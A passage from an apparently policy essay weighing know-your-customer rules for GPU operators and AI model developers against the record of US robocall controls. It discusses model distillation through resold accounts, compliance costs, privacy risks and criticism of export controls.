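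It is hard to credit any one rule with the improvement, because signing, the register, traceback and call blocking all spread during the same few years. Canada offers little comparison because it required signing from 30 November 2021, only five months after the United States. The measures also depend on one another, and the FCC says they are only as effective as the companies that carry them out.

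The clearest success is still the 80% fall in car-warranty calls when the FCC told carriers to act against the Sumco Panama group. The spread of call blocking could hardly have caused such a sudden drop in one kind of call, though Ohio's lawsuit may have contributed. The evidence is therefore stronger for identifying a particular source and making every carrier refuse its calls than for any general duty to check customers.

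Even an 80% reduction might not protect an AI developer. Each robocall is a separate attempt at fraud, so stopping 80% of them should prevent much of the harm. But a rival copying a model needs only to collect enough answers. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 50 to 133 billion per company if split equally. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. If Anthropic had blocked 80% of the exchanges, each company would still have had 10 to 27 billion tokens, more than DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The comparison is rough, since not every token is useful for training. But CNAS also points out that once one Chinese company has copied a model's abilities, others can copy them from that company.

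A rule that only partly succeeds would be more useful with GPUs, because a company that loses 80% of its rented chips has to train a smaller model or wait much longer. But if the rule stops four companies out of five completely, the fifth can still train its model at full speed.

### Privacy, cost and competition

These rules would burden the customers of GPU operators and the customers of model developers very differently. A GPU rule mostly affects companies that spend millions of dollars, and the operator can tell from its bills when a customer has crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim chose a threshold that providers can check this way partly so that they would not have to look at customers' code or data.

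An identity check for every user of a popular model would also affect students and hobbyists. Anthropic now requests identity documents and selfies only from some users. A developer that held them for every user would be a valuable target for thieves. Account merchants need identities that pass checks, so they could use leaked documents to open and sell the kind of accounts that the rule was meant to prevent.

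Checks also cost the most, relative to revenue, on small accounts. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. An operator that rented out 800 H100s for two months at $2 per chip per hour would bring in about $2.3 million, so a $5,000 investigation of the tenant would take about 0.2% of the revenue. A small reseller of model access that makes $30 a year from each customer would spend a third of that on a $10 identity check. The FCC's proposals raise the same concern for telephone service because, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), they would put new obligations on the companies that serve end users directly, including resellers.

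Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have little effect on competition because they would cover only customers with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning doesn't apply to the November 2026 rule, whose threshold is about 760 H100s. At $2 an hour each, those would cost only about $1.1 million a month, so the rule can affect much smaller cloud companies.

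Small resellers of model access could also lose customers to the developer if they had to give it their customer lists, and they lack the protection that section 222(b) gives telephone carriers.

### Going after resellers, and the case against denying access

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Ibrahim Dagher, Kevin Xiao and Tal Feldman, 2026) describes the sale of American models to China through relays as illegal and says Washington has the tools to go after the resellers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published a week later, argues that the government must treat the security of leading AI companies as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

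The telephone record partly supports the second claim. A developer can close only its own accounts, while a regulator can make a whole industry refuse a company. The first claim is easier to defend for fraud than for resale in general. CNAS thinks using stolen or false credentials may already break American laws on wire fraud and computer misuse, but it wants new legal powers against the intermediaries and laboratories that use such credentials.

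The closest criticism is about denying access rather than identifying customers. Another essay in Lawfare calls the chip export controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", arguing that China's gap with the United States narrowed despite three years of restrictions, and that the restrictions may have pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. Chinese models with published weights rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Those figures show that many customers like the Chinese models, but they don't show that export controls caused the models' success.

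This criticism would largely not apply to a rule that required suppliers to record who their customers were but not to refuse anyone. Under the main rules now in force, customers are identified so that some can be refused. Anthropic asks who owns a company so that it can turn away Chinese-owned ones, and under the November rule, large GPU tenants are identified so that the government can refuse a licence.

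*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) questions whether distillation is wrong at all. It argues that Washington treats American laboratories' training on the world's writing as fair use but calls Chinese laboratories' training on American models' answers a "malicious attack". If Klaassen is right, the case for KYC has to rest on fraud, cyberattacks and export control. These are good reasons to investigate an account opened with a stolen card, but weak reasons to require a passport from every student.
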